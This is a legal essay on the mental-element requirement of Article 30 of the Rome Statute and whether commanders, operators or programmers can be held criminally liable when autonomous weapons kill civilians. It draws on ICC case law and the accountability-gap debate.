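# Intent and Knowledge under Article 30 of the Rome Statute and Accountability for Autonomous Weapons

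## What the prosecutor must prove about the accused's state of mind

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets the state of mind that a prosecutor must normally prove to convict someone, known as the mental element or mens rea. Its application to autonomous weapons is disputed because these weapons can kill people whom nobody meant to kill. For example, an officer might activate a weapon programmed to attack tanks, and it might strike a bus full of civilians. The officer meant to destroy tanks and did not expect the weapon to hit a bus. Human Rights Watch and many criminal lawyers argue that there may then be nobody the Court can convict under the Statute, which they call an accountability gap.

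An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 uses nearly the same wording. This definition excludes drones whose remote pilots pick the targets, and decision-support software that proposes targets to a human who formally decides. The last human decision with an autonomous weapon is to switch it on, perhaps hours before it fires and without knowing which vehicle it will pick. A court would have to judge what the person who switched it on intended and knew at that moment.

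Article 1 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* establishes the ICC as a permanent court with jurisdiction over "persons" for the most serious international crimes. It may act where national courts fail to do justice. Article 25 limits "persons" to natural persons, meaning human beings. The Nuremberg judges had taken the same view in 1946, when they wrote that men, not "abstract entities", commit international crimes. At the Rome conference, France proposed that the Court also try companies and other legal persons, but the proposal failed because time was short and many states' own laws did not recognise corporate criminal liability. Since neither the weapon nor the firm that built it can stand trial, the prosecutor must charge an individual and prove beyond reasonable doubt what was in that person's mind.

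### Intent and knowledge

Under Article 30(1), "unless otherwise provided", a person is punishable only if the material elements of the crime "are committed with intent and knowledge". The material elements are everything in the crime's definition except the state of mind, namely conduct, consequences and circumstances. In its 2014 judgment on Germain Katanga, a militia commander tried over a massacre in the Congolese village of Bogoro, a trial chamber of the International Criminal Court said judges must sort each offence into these parts before applying Article 30, because the test differs from part to part (para. 771).

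In a murder charge over the bus, the conduct is activating the weapon, the consequence is the passengers' deaths, and one of the circumstances is that the passengers were civilians. For conduct, Article 30(2) requires only that the person "means to engage in the conduct". The Katanga judges explained at paragraph 774 that this means the accused must have acted deliberately, whatever result the accused expected. An officer who presses the switch on purpose therefore meets the requirement, but one whose sleeve catches it does not.

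For a consequence, paragraph 2 requires the prosecutor to prove that the accused meant to cause it or was "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Paragraph 3 defines knowledge of a consequence in the same terms. For a circumstance, the prosecutor must prove knowledge, which paragraph 3 defines as awareness that the circumstance exists. So when nobody wanted the deaths, the prosecutor can prove that element only by showing that the accused knew they would happen.

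The words "unless otherwise provided" make Article 30's requirement of intent and knowledge a default. In the International Criminal Court's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), on the charges against the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, the judges accepted at paragraph 353 that a different standard may come from the Statute or from the Elements of Crimes, the document that spells out each offence. Some exceptions lower the standard. Military commanders can be criminally responsible for crimes by their forces that they "should have known" about, and a recruiter of child soldiers can be guilty without knowing that the children were under fifteen. Other exceptions raise the standard by requiring a specific purpose in addition to intent and knowledge, as with the war crimes of torture and pillaging.

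It is less settled whether a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact can be treated as knowing it. An officer might leave a test report unopened because it is likely to show that the weapon confuses buses with tanks. English courts treat such "wilful blindness" as knowledge. Badar (2009), in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*, called it an open question whether Article 30 does the same, and read the English doctrine narrowly, as covering only a person who is virtually certain of the fact and declines the final confirmation. On that view, the unopened report helps the prosecutor only if the officer already had a very good idea of its contents.

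### From direct intent to negligence

Criminal lawyers arrange guilty states of mind on a scale. The table applies this scale to an officer who activates the weapon, where the consequence is the bus passengers' deaths, and shows how the Court now treats each state of mind under Article 30.

| State of mind | What the officer had in mind | Enough under the default rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Wanted the passengers dead and used the weapon to kill them | Yes |
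| Indirect intent | Wanted tanks destroyed, but knew that the weapon fires on every large vehicle and that the bus was in its path | Yes |
| Dolus eventualis | Saw that the weapon might take the bus for a tank, and accepted that outcome | No |
| Recklessness | Knew of a substantial, unjustified risk to the bus and took it, whether or not reconciled to the deaths | No |
| Negligence | Never thought about buses, though a reasonable officer would have | No |

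An accused person has indirect intent if they know that a result will follow from their conduct, even if they sincerely regret it. Badar borrows the example of a soldier who sets out to destroy a building while knowing that there are civilians inside. The soldier does not wish to kill them, but if the building falls and they die, Article 30 treats the killing as intended.

Dolus eventualis, a concept from civil-law systems such as Germany's, and the similar common-law concept of recklessness are harder to tell apart. Both involve a known risk, but dolus eventualis also requires that the person accept the result. The judges in Bemba noted that courts generally treat the two as equivalent. However, ICC judges had relied on the difference only two years earlier, and it could matter a good deal for autonomous weapons. Two officers may read the same error rate in a weapon's manual, and one may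 accept that it could hit a bus while the other trusts that it won't because the chosen road is quiet. Only the first officer has the acceptance that dolus eventualis requires.

### How the Court drew the line

The question arose in the Court's first case, against Thomas Lubanga, who led an armed group in Ituri, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The prosecution charged him with recruiting children under fifteen and using them in combat. Before a trial can open, a pre-trial chamber must confirm the charges by finding substantial grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime. In the International Criminal Court's *Décision sur la confirmation des charges* (2007), Pre-Trial Chamber I found that "intent" and "knowledge", read together, require an element of will (paragraph 351). It held that direct intent, indirect intent and dolus eventualis all satisfy this requirement,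 noting that the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda had already used all three (paragraph 352).

The chamber then required different proof of acceptance depending on the level of risk. If the risk was high, judges could infer acceptance when the suspect saw a substantial likelihood of the crime and went ahead anyway (paragraph 353). If the risk was low, the suspect must have clearly or expressly accepted the result (paragraph 354). Without acceptance, there was no intent. In a footnote, the chamber gave the example of a taxi driver who takes a local road very fast, trusting in skill at the wheel to prevent any accident. Such a driver is reckless, and the judges held that neither recklessness nor negligence meets Article 30.

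If this reading had lasted, an officer who was indifferent to the possibility that a bus would burn could have faced criminal liability. But the reading was poorly supported. The chamber did little to explain how an accused who thought a result merely possible could be aware that it "will occur", and the tribunals it relied on had statutes with no counterpart to Article 30. When the same chamber confirmed charges against Katanga in September 2008, it relied on direct and indirect intent and, as Badar records, did not address whether dolus eventualis had any place in the article. Katanga's lawyers still sought leave to appeal, complaining that the concept was being introduced indirectly.

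In its 2009 Bemba decision, Pre-Trial Chamber II held that Article 30 does not cover dolus eventualis, recklessness or any lower form of fault (para. 360). Bemba's troops had crossed into the Central African Republic in 2002 and were accused of murder, rape and pillage there. The prosecution's main theory was that Bemba had committed the crimes jointly with others under a common plan, so the judges had to decide what he must have foreseen to be liable.

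The judges started with the wording of Article 30, writing at paragraph 362 that "will occur" describes something inevitable and that "in the ordinary course of events" softens this only slightly. Together the phrases set a standard of "virtual certainty", meaning that the consequence will follow unless something unforeseen prevents it. The judges added at paragraph 363 that the drafters could have written "may occur" or "might occur" if they had wanted to include mere possibility.

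In paragraphs 364 to 368, the judges turn to the drafting history, which treaty law lets them use to confirm a reading of the text. Dolus eventualis and recklessness first appeared in an annex to a 1995 committee report, as concepts for later discussion. A 1996 compilation of proposals included a definition of recklessness, with a note that both concepts needed further thought. Dolus eventualis then disappeared from the drafts, while the paragraph on recklessness remained until a working group deleted it at the Rome conference. The clause on consequences that "will occur in the ordinary course of events" was already in the 1996 text with its exact current wording, and was never put in the square brackets that mark disputed wording. Because the drafts contained both that clause and the recklessness paragraph, the judges concluded that the two could not have meant the same thing.

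The deletion is probably weaker evidence than the judges made it. According to the 1996 note, the paragraph defined recklessness only for crimes whose definitions mentioned it, so drafters might have cut it simply because it was unused. But the note also supports the judges' conclusion, because it described intent and knowledge as the general rule in all situations. Even people who wanted recklessness in the Statute saw it as an exception that had to be written in. The judges also relied, at paragraph 369, on Article 22, which requires a strict reading of the definitions of crimes. In their view, widening liability would have meant applying the law as it ought to be rather than as it was.

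Applying the stricter test, the chamber found that Bemba lacked the state of mind required for joint commission. It sent him to trial only as a commander answerable for his troops, under a separate standard.

Two judgments in 2014 settled, for practical purposes, how certain a consequence must be. In March, the Katanga trial chamber adopted the Bemba analysis and held that the standard is near but not absolute certainty, observing that absolute certainty about the future is impossible to prove (para. 776). From the accused's perspective, the chamber said, it must be "nigh on impossible" to imagine that the consequence will not follow (para. 777).

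In December the Appeals Chamber of the International Criminal Court reached the same standard, virtual certainty, in Lubanga's own case. The trial judges who convicted him had excluded dolus eventualis, yet they wrote that his common plan had to carry a "sufficient risk" of crime. Lubanga argued that this wording allowed a lower standard, while the prosecution replied that he was wrong to demand virtual certainty. The Appeals Chamber agreed with him on the law at paragraph 447, because Article 30 does not mention risk and uses "will" rather than "may" or "could". At paragraph 449 it added that the trial judges should have avoided the "confusing" references to risk. It still ruled against him because the trial judges had, in substance, required awareness that the crimes would occur.

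Lubanga's plan was to build an effective army and control Ituri, which is not in itself a crime under the Statute. The Appeals Chamber held that, in the circumstances he and his associates knew about, carrying out the plan was virtually certain to bring in children under fifteen (para. 451). The supporting findings included that the recruitment of children had begun before the period of the charges and that the group knew it was continuing (para. 455). Evidence of what had already happened thus helped substantially to prove what the accused knew would happen next. For an officer using an autonomous weapon, the equivalent evidence would be the logs of earlier strikes.

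Whether a commander is "aware" that civilians will die can depend on whether judges look at each attack or at the campaign as a whole. If a weapon wrongly strikes a civilian vehicle in one activation out of 200, an officer who activates it once has good reason to expect that no civilian vehicle will be hit. But if a general orders 1,000 activations and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such strike is 1 − 0.995^1000, or more than 99 percent. The Lubanga case gives some support to looking at the whole campaign, since the plan there unfolded over a long period. However, recruiting children was a regular product of that plan, whereas hitting a civilian vehicle would be a rare malfunction in a run of lawful attacks, and a court might well refuse to add up small risks in this way.

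More recent case law applies the strict test both to convict and to acquit. According to Human Rights Watch's *Central African Republic ICC convicts two anti-balaka leaders* (2025), on 24 July 2025 the judges convicted the militia leader Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona on charges involving 28 war crimes and crimes against humanity and sentenced him to 12 years. They did not convict him of rape. According to Minguet (2025), in *The ICC's Handling of Sexual Violence in the Yekatom and Ngaïssona Case*, they accepted that sexual violence had occurred but found that he lacked "virtual certainty" that rape would follow in the ordinary course of events. Minguet finds the reasoning weak and thinks it neglects how hard such crimes are to prove. If judges will not infer virtual certainty about rape by a militia during a campaign against civilians, they seem unlikely to infer it from a modest error rate in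 a targeting program. They could still depart from this approach, because Article 21 of the Statute permits the Court to follow its earlier decisions but does not require it to.

### "Wilfully" in the older law

The law of war did not always require so much. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" where death or serious injury results. In 2003, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted that word in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo as its men shelled and sniped at residents. They held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence (para. 54), and required only that the attacker knew or should have known that the victims were civilians (para. 55).

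The Galić judges took their definition of recklessness from the Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I, which describes someone who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". This is closer to dolus eventualis than to common-law recklessness because it includes acceptance of the result. Galić therefore clearly covers an officer who accepts that civilians may die, but it is arguable whether it also covers one who sees the risk and trusts that the road will be empty. Under Article 30, the ICC's default rule, neither officer intends the deaths. The Rome Statute keeps the older word "wilful" in its crime of "wilful killing", and lawyers dispute whether that word displaces the default rule for that crime.

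### Mistake of fact

An officer charged over the bus would most naturally say, "I thought it would only attack tanks." Under Article 32 of the Statute, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility "only if it negates the mental element required by the crime". This adds little to Article 30, because an accused who honestly believed that no civilian would be hit was not aware that civilians would die, so the prosecution's case already fails. The text does not require the mistake to be reasonable. Judges are less likely to believe an accused who claims an absurd mistake, but if they do, the mental element is missing. Reasonableness does matter for crimes where "should have known" is enough, because a careless mistake is then itself the fault.

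Some mistakes do not help the accused. If an officer believed that the bus carried teachers when it carried nurses, the mistake makes no legal difference. Believing that the Statute permits attacks on buses does not help either, because under Article 32, ignorance of what counts as a crime is generally not an excuse.

Article 32 concerns only mistakes made by the accused. If the software classifies a bus as a tank, what matters under the article is what the officer believed about the weapon and its surroundings. An officer who had read that the software goes wrong once in 200 activations was not mistaken and cannot rely on Article 32. On a charge of murder for a single activation, that officer would still have a defence under Article 30, because a known chance of one in 200 falls far short of awareness that the passengers will die.

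## Prosecuting the person who used the weapon

The officer who activated the weapon only once cannot be convicted of murder unless the prosecutor proves that the officer knew the passengers were almost certain to die. The Statute also contains two war crimes designed for attacks in combat, and neither requires anyone to have died. Article 8(2)(b)(i) punishes intentionally directing attacks against civilians. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) punishes launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The table sets out what the Elements of Crimes require for each.

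| | Attacking civilians, Article 8(2)(b)(i) | Excessive attack, Article 8(2)(b)(iv) |
|---|---|---|
| What the accused did | Directed an attack whose object was civilians | Launched an attack that would cause clearly excessive civilian harm |
| What the accused had in mind | Intended civilians to be the object of the attack | Knew that the attack would cause harm on that scale |
| Typical case | A gunner shells a market to kill the shoppers | A pilot bombs a full apartment block to kill one sniper, knowing that it will collapse |
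| Equivalent for civil wars | Article 8(2)(e)(i) | None |

The Rome Statute makes launching a clearly disproportionate attack a war crime in international conflicts but not in civil wars, which is a practical problem. ICC judges classed the fighting in the Lubanga and Katanga cases as internal, and the same rules would apply to an army that used autonomous weapons against rebels at home. The prosecutor could then charge the crime of attacking civilians, but not that of launching a disproportionate attack.

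The Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, meaning an attack that the attacker does not or cannot aim at a specific military target, or cannot limit to one. Additional Protocol I treats such an attack as a grave breach if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive civilian loss, but the drafters at Rome did not include that offence under its own name. ICC judges have partly filled this gap by interpretation. In July 2019 they convicted Bosco Ntaganda, a senior commander in Lubanga's armed group, of attacking civilians under the civil-war provision. They held at paragraph 921 that an indiscriminate attack may count as an intentional attack on civilians, especially where the damage to civilians is so great that the attacker appears to have "meant to target civilian objectives".

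The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) relies on that passage. It adds that using a weapon with indiscriminate effects can itself be evidence of intent, and gives the example of a destructive computer worm that spreads indiscriminately to many kinds of system. An officer who releases into a city a weapon that cannot tell buses from tanks is in a similar position to someone who releases such a worm.

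It is unclear how often an autonomous weapons system (AWS) must err to count as inherently indiscriminate. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Bo asks whether an error rate of 50 or 70 percent would be enough, and finds wide disagreement about how much error is tolerable. The Ntaganda judges inferred the attacker's purpose from the scale of the damage. One burnt bus among many correctly chosen tanks would give them little basis for such an inference.

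### The argument that users will escape

*Mind the Gap*, published in April 2015 by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes the best-known argument that there is an accountability gap. It concerns weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, including those whose human supervisor has too little say to make a difference. The weapon cannot be the defendant, partly because it has no intentions and punishment would mean nothing to a machine, so the remaining candidate is the person who deployed it.

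Human Rights Watch uses two analogies to assess the user's liability. If the weapon is like a soldier, its commander is directly responsible for what he or she ordered. Nobody ordered an attack on the bus. The commander ordered only the deployment, so liability depends on whether deploying the weapon in those circumstances amounted to an intention to commit an indiscriminate attack. If the weapon is like a rifle, its user would normally be responsible for what it hits, but this user probably did not foresee that it would hit civilians. Human Rights Watch concludes that, on either analogy, the user is directly responsible only if he or she deployed the weapon "intending to commit a crime, such as willfully killing civilians". It also expects problems with proof, because the operator and the programmers both give the weapon something like orders and could blame each other.

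This is too narrow as a statement of the Statute's default rule. Article 30 also covers an accused who was virtually certain of the result without wanting it, such as the officer who knows that the weapon fires on every large vehicle and that the bus is in its path. *Mind the Gap* comes closer to the rule at the start of the same chapter, where it refers to "criminal intent or at least knowledge", but its conclusion on direct responsibility omits knowledge. Its notes cite Articles 1, 8, 25 and 28 of the Statute but not Article 30.

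The narrow formula is nearly right, however, for the crime of attacking civilians. For that crime, the Elements require that the accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack, and Bo cites the 2008 pre-trial decision in the Katanga case for the view that war crimes of this kind require direct intent. Human Rights Watch therefore understates what a prosecutor could do with a murder charge, but its position is well supported for the charge that most obviously fits an attack on a bus.

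Its other premise, that the user would not foresee the error, is less convincing today. In 2015 Human Rights Watch was writing about weapons that it said did not yet exist. An army that tests a weapon before fielding it will have an estimate of how often it makes errors. Its officers will then foresee errors in general but not any particular one, and the question is whether that is enough to satisfy Article 30.

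### Does a known error rate amount to knowledge?

Suppose the weapon picks the wrong kind of vehicle in 1 percent of its engagements, each being one attack on one vehicle. (The figures in this example are illustrative.) A 1 percent chance of error in a single engagement is far below virtual certainty.

If each engagement has an independent 1 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error passes 99 percent at the 459th engagement. Over a campaign of 1,000 engagements, that chance is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996 percent, and the general who plans the campaign should expect around ten errors. The Court has never put a percentage on virtual certainty, but few predictions are more certain than 99.996 percent.

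A prosecutor could argue that this counts as awareness that a consequence "will occur", since Article 30 does not require the accused to know who will die, or when. Someone who leaves a bomb in a crowded station does not know who the victims will be either. The defence would have several answers.

An error is nearly certain only across the whole campaign. If a hundred officers each order ten engagements, each officer faces just under a 10 percent chance of an error. Only the people who planned all 1,000 engagements could be virtually certain that an error would occur.

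An error may also kill no civilians, since the weapon might mistake an army lorry or an abandoned tractor for a tank. If only one in ten of the wrongly chosen vehicles carries civilians, the chance that the campaign hits at least one such vehicle falls to about 63 percent.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because every copy of the weapon runs the same software and will tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions. Suppose the 1 percent is an average, and the weapon errs 10 percent of the time in one region out of ten, where the local buses look like armoured vehicles, and never errs elsewhere. A general who fights the whole campaign in one region, without knowing which kind it is, faces a chance of about 10 percent that anything will go wrong. But once the weapon hits the first buses, the general knows which kind of region it is. The clustering of errors then helps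 the prosecutor, because anyone who reads the strike logs and keeps using the weapon there can expect more such errors.

The hardest objection for a prosecutor to answer is probably that the same arithmetic would make nearly every large military campaign murder. Artillery shells and guided bombs also go astray at some known rate, so any general who fights a long war is practically certain to kill civilians by accident. If that certainty were enough for murder, even campaigns that obey the law of war, which tolerates some incidental civilian harm, would qualify. Judges would look for a way to avoid that result, and the easiest is to ask what the accused knew about each attack.

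Even if a court accepted that the general knew about ten vehicles would be hit by mistake, the charge of attacking civilians could still fail. The Elements require that civilians be the object of the attack, and foreseeing that they will be hit is not enough. The object of all 1,000 engagements was tanks.

The excessive-attack charge looks more promising because it covers harm that the attacker knows the attack will cause but does not seek. Applying it to a whole campaign has some support. In March 2024 ICC judges issued arrest warrants that included this charge against two Russian commanders, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov, over a series of strikes on Ukraine's power grid. But a prosecutor who adds up the engagements to make the harm certain must also add up the military advantage. If all ten errors hit buses with 40 people aboard, 400 civilians die, and the defence would weigh those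 deaths against 990 destroyed tanks. The law does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. A footnote in the Elements also requires the accused to have made the value judgement that the harm would be clearly excessive, and few generals will have recorded such a judgement in writing.

Taken alone, the strike on the bus is plainly excessive, since it destroyed nothing of military value. But the officer activated the weapon expecting it to destroy a tank.

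### Whose act is the strike?

The argument so far depends on treating the weapon's strike on the bus as an attack by the officer. The legal scholar Paola Gaeta questioned this in a 2023 article on who acts when an autonomous weapon strikes. As Bo reports Gaeta's point, the degree of autonomy makes it unclear whether an unlawful attack caused by a system failure counts as the user's act. The officer switched the weapon on, but the software selected the vehicle later, and if it malfunctioned, it did something the officer had not told it to do. If the strike is not the officer's act, the case fails regardless of the officer's intent.

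Article 25 of the Rome Statute allows a conviction for committing a crime "through another person", even one who is not criminally responsible, such as a child. A weapon is not a person, so the prosecutor must instead show that the officer who used it carried out the attack individually or jointly with other people.

The usual view is that the weapon is a tool. In *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes*, a paper for the British institute Chatham House, Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem (2026) write that AI cannot itself commit crimes under the Statute, but that operators, commanders, programmers and developers can use it as a tool. The prosecutors' example of the computer worm relies on the same idea, since whoever releases the worm does not choose each machine it infects. Similarly, people have laid mines for more than a century without knowing who would step on them.

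The comparison with a mine works as long as the weapon does roughly what its user set it to do. It is weaker for an unexpected failure, the case that troubles Gaeta. A person who lays a mine knows that it will go off under anything heavy enough, whereas an officer who activates an anti-tank weapon has been told that it ignores buses. In practice, the more doubt there is that the officer knew what would happen, the more doubt there will tend to be that the failure was the officer's act, because it is easier to attribute a failure to an officer who understood how the weapon fails.

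### Failing to stop the weapon

Some autonomous weapons let a human watch and abort an attack. If people mainly supervise, the human conduct behind a civilian death will usually be an omission, such as a failure to watch or intervene. Bo therefore predicts that prosecutions will shift from active attacks towards omissions. An earlier article by Bo, from 2023, is about failures to stop autonomous weapons.

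Charging an omission helps the prosecutor mainly because the court can then assess what the officer knew and intended when the attack could still be stopped, rather than at launch. Suppose the officer is watching a video feed, sees the weapon lock on to a vehicle, recognises it as a bus and has ten seconds to press the abort button. The weapon's error rate no longer matters, because the officer knows what is about to happen to these passengers. An officer who lets the attack continue at that point also comes much closer to making civilians the object of the attack.

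Prosecuting an officer for failing to stop an attack is difficult because the Rome Statute has no general rule on when a failure to act amounts to committing a crime. It lacks one because delegates at Rome dropped a draft article on the subject. A prosecutor would have to find a duty to act elsewhere. The best candidate is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Whether breaking that duty makes the officer a perpetrator under the Statute is debatable.

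An omission charge also requires an officer who saw the bus and could have stopped the attack. A supervisor who was looking at another screen lacked the required knowledge, and carelessness does not satisfy Article 30. Bo thinks that the mental element will probably move towards knowledge and risk as well, so that courts ask how foreseeable the harm was, but the Court's case law currently requires virtual certainty. For many weapons, an abort button will be of little use anyway, because speed is a main reason for building them. Human Rights Watch notes that a weapon able to attack faster than a person can think is particularly hard to interrupt.

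### Soldiers make honest mistakes too

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller accepts that some deaths caused by autonomous weapons will go unpunished, but he does not consider this a reason to object to the weapons. In a 2023 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Heller pointed out that human soldiers already kill civilians by accident without committing a crime. A soldier may fire at a vehicle because he mistakes it for an enemy tank. A normally reliable cruise missile may malfunction, and the soldier who launched it is not guilty if he had no reason to suspect that it would. On this view, an accountability gap matters only if it is larger than the gap when states use only human soldiers. Heller expects it to be smaller, because machines should misidentify fewer targets than frightened, tired or biased people do.

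Heller is right about the law. If a human gunner had hit the bus in the honest belief that it was a tank, Article 32 would lead to an acquittal, and the passengers' families would be no better off than if an autonomous weapon had hit it.

In a 2025 reply to Heller, Bo concedes that the gap exists but disputes that anyone has to accept it. Bo attributes it partly to law that mainly criminalises intended harm and partly to a lack of political will to pursue unintended harm. Drawing on work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, Bo adds that armies use the word "mistake" too freely. Many people contribute to a strike, and when it goes wrong each can point to someone else. For example, an analyst can say they felt pressed to give a low casualty estimate, and the commander can say they relied on it. Software adds more people to that chain, including those who labelled its training data.

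Bo also challenges Heller's comparison between human and machine error. Heller would need to know how often human soldiers misidentify targets to show that machines make fewer mistakes, and those statistics are lacking. The machine's error rate is also uncertain, because testers measure it on a sample of data and the weapon may do worse in a new place. People and software also increasingly choose targets together, so it is often impossible to attribute an error to one or the other.

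These are equally good reasons to distrust any confident claim that autonomous weapons will shrink or widen the gap. Still, it matters whether a soldier or software picks the target. A court can hold a human soldier directly responsible for a crime even when the commander escapes liability, as Human Rights Watch points out. Investigators can also question a soldier who claims an honest mistake, and the claim may fail if they find out what the soldier could see. When software picks the target, nobody saw the bus, so there is no such claim to test. Investigators can only examine what the officer knew at activation, which may be very little.

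Bo also warns of the opposite danger, that courts under pressure to convict someone could blame the officer who pressed the switch, even though other people had decided how the weapon would behave. Investigators of some plane crashes similarly went on blaming the pilot, the nearest human, as automation took over more of the flying.

### The Prosecutor's policy

The Court's prosecutors briefly addressed the problem in paragraph 87 of the March 2025 draft of their policy on cyber-enabled crimes, where they described autonomous AI tools with effects that neither their designers nor their users intended or even foresaw. They wrote that such cases would probably have to be addressed one day, and that the Court would have to decide them on the same principles as any other case, including proof of the mental element. They named Article 30 and Article 32, on mistakes, as particularly relevant. They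 did not explain what "ordinary course of events" means when nobody can fully predict an AI system's output, which is another form of the problem raised by the 1 percent error rate. In its *Position Paper*, a working group of the ICCBA, the Court's bar association, welcomed the draft's coverage of conduct facilitated by AI and recommended improvements.

The prosecutors issued the final policy on 3 December 2025. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), it recognises that AI could facilitate international crimes and that prosecutors need to understand how autonomous AI systems affect responsibility. Under paragraph 170, extracted in the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute serious international crimes* (2025), prosecutors will investigate crimes committed in the course of business on the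 same terms as any others. The policy creates no new crimes and does not extend the Court's jurisdiction (CADE, *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes*).

When Bo's reply to Heller appeared in May 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system. After the final policy came out, CADE knew of no public ICC case focused on cyber-enabled crimes.

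## Prosecuting the commander or the programmer

If a prosecutor cannot convict the officer who activated the weapon, the next candidates are that officer's superiors and the people who wrote the software. Command responsibility, set out in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, makes superiors criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes that they fail to prevent or punish. It appeals to those who want to close the accountability gap because a military commander can be guilty without intending or knowing about the crime. It is enough that the commander "should have known", a far lower standard than the virtual certainty that Article 30 normally requires.

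### What Article 28 requires

Article 28 has one set of rules for military commanders, including anyone who in practice acts as one, and another for civilian superiors.

| What the prosecutor must prove | Military commander | Civilian superior |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Had forces under effective control | Had subordinates under effective control |
| A crime | The forces committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction | The subordinates did so, in activities for which the superior was responsible |
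| State of mind | Knew or should have known of the crime | Knew of it, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it |
| Failure to act | Did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crime, or to report it | Same |
| Link | The crime resulted from a failure to control the forces properly | Same |

Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish crimes or to refer them to the authorities. A rebel leader with no official rank can have it, and a general whose orders nobody follows may not. The required link between the commander's failure and the crime is fairly loose. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, reports that the pre-trial judges in the Bemba case asked only whether the commander's omission had increased the risk of the crimes (para. 425).

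The same judges read "should have known" as a negligence standard. In their view, a commander who has "merely been negligent in failing to acquire knowledge" of the troops' crimes is liable (para. 432), and commanders have an active duty to find out what their troops are doing, regardless of the information available to them (para. 433). A commentary published on International Justice Monitor, a website that followed the Court's trials, criticized the judges for relying on a trial judgment against the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić without noting that appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal had rejected the relevant passage in 2004.

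The criticism is fair, but it weakens the judges' citation more than their conclusion. As Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, the Blaškić appeal judges refused to read "had reason to know", the phrase in their own statute, to mean "should have known". The drafters of the Rome Statute, however, chose the words "should have known". The negligence reading has still had little testing, because the judges who later tried Bemba found that he actually knew of the crimes.

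The test for civilian superiors matters for people such as ministers and the heads of software companies. In November 2024 ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, partly on the basis that they were responsible as civilian superiors for attacks on civilians. The prosecutor must show that clear information was available to the superior, who chose to disregard it, so a civilian superior who carelessly fails to ask questions is not liable.

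### How the case against Bemba failed

Bemba's troops fought in the Central African Republic while he mostly remained across the border in the Congo. When his trial opened, International Justice Monitor (2010) expected the defence to argue that he had met his duty to stay informed by receiving regular reports from the field, and that those reports left out the alleged crimes. The International Criminal Court convicted him in March 2016 and later sentenced him to 18 years.

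In June 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba by three votes to two. The majority excluded many of the individual criminal acts because the charges had not properly covered them. For the rest, it found that the trial judges had wrongly concluded that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. They had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating troops in a foreign country from a distance, held the shortcomings of his inquiries against him personally, and counted his wish to protect his movement's reputation against him. The majority said that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and it did not need to decide what Bemba had known.

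The acquittal would help a commander whose unit used an autonomous weapon abroad. Suppose the weapon strikes a bus, and a general at headquarters orders an inquiry and a software fix. Even if the inquiry is poor and the fix doesn't work, the general can still argue that these steps were reasonable given the information and powers he had at the time. To reject that argument, judges would have to do more than list measures that might have prevented another strike.

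### Weapon or officer: who is the subordinate?

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* gives four reasons why command responsibility would seldom apply to autonomous weapons. The report assumes that the weapon takes the place of the subordinate soldier. A prosecutor could instead treat the officer who activated the weapon as the subordinate and charge that officer's superior, such as the colonel above a captain. The report's objections are much weaker against this approach.

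One objection to prosecuting the commander is that a machine cannot commit a crime, because it has no state of mind, and without a subordinate's crime the commander has nothing to answer for. The international lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias proposed a way round this in 2020. Some scholars hold that a superior remains liable when the subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, because the act is still unlawful. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that the outward part of the crime is enough, so a weapon that attacks civilians could make its commander liable.

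Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that excuses apply to people in exceptional circumstances, whereas a machine can never have the required state of mind. The Statute's wording supports Spadaro. Article 28 refers to "crimes within the jurisdiction of the Court", and killing civilians without a guilty state of mind is not such a crime.

If the captain is the subordinate, a crime is possible, but the prosecutor must prove all of it, including the captain's intent and knowledge. Suppose the colonel carelessly failed to read a series of reports that the weapon confuses buses with tanks, and the captain never received them. The captain committed no crime by activating the weapon, so the colonel is not responsible for one under Article 28. The words "should have known" reduce only what the prosecutor must prove about the colonel. The prosecutor can use Article 28 only if the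 captain is guilty, for example because he sent the weapon down a road full of refugees knowing that it would fire on every vehicle. The colonel could then be liable for failing to find out about the crime.

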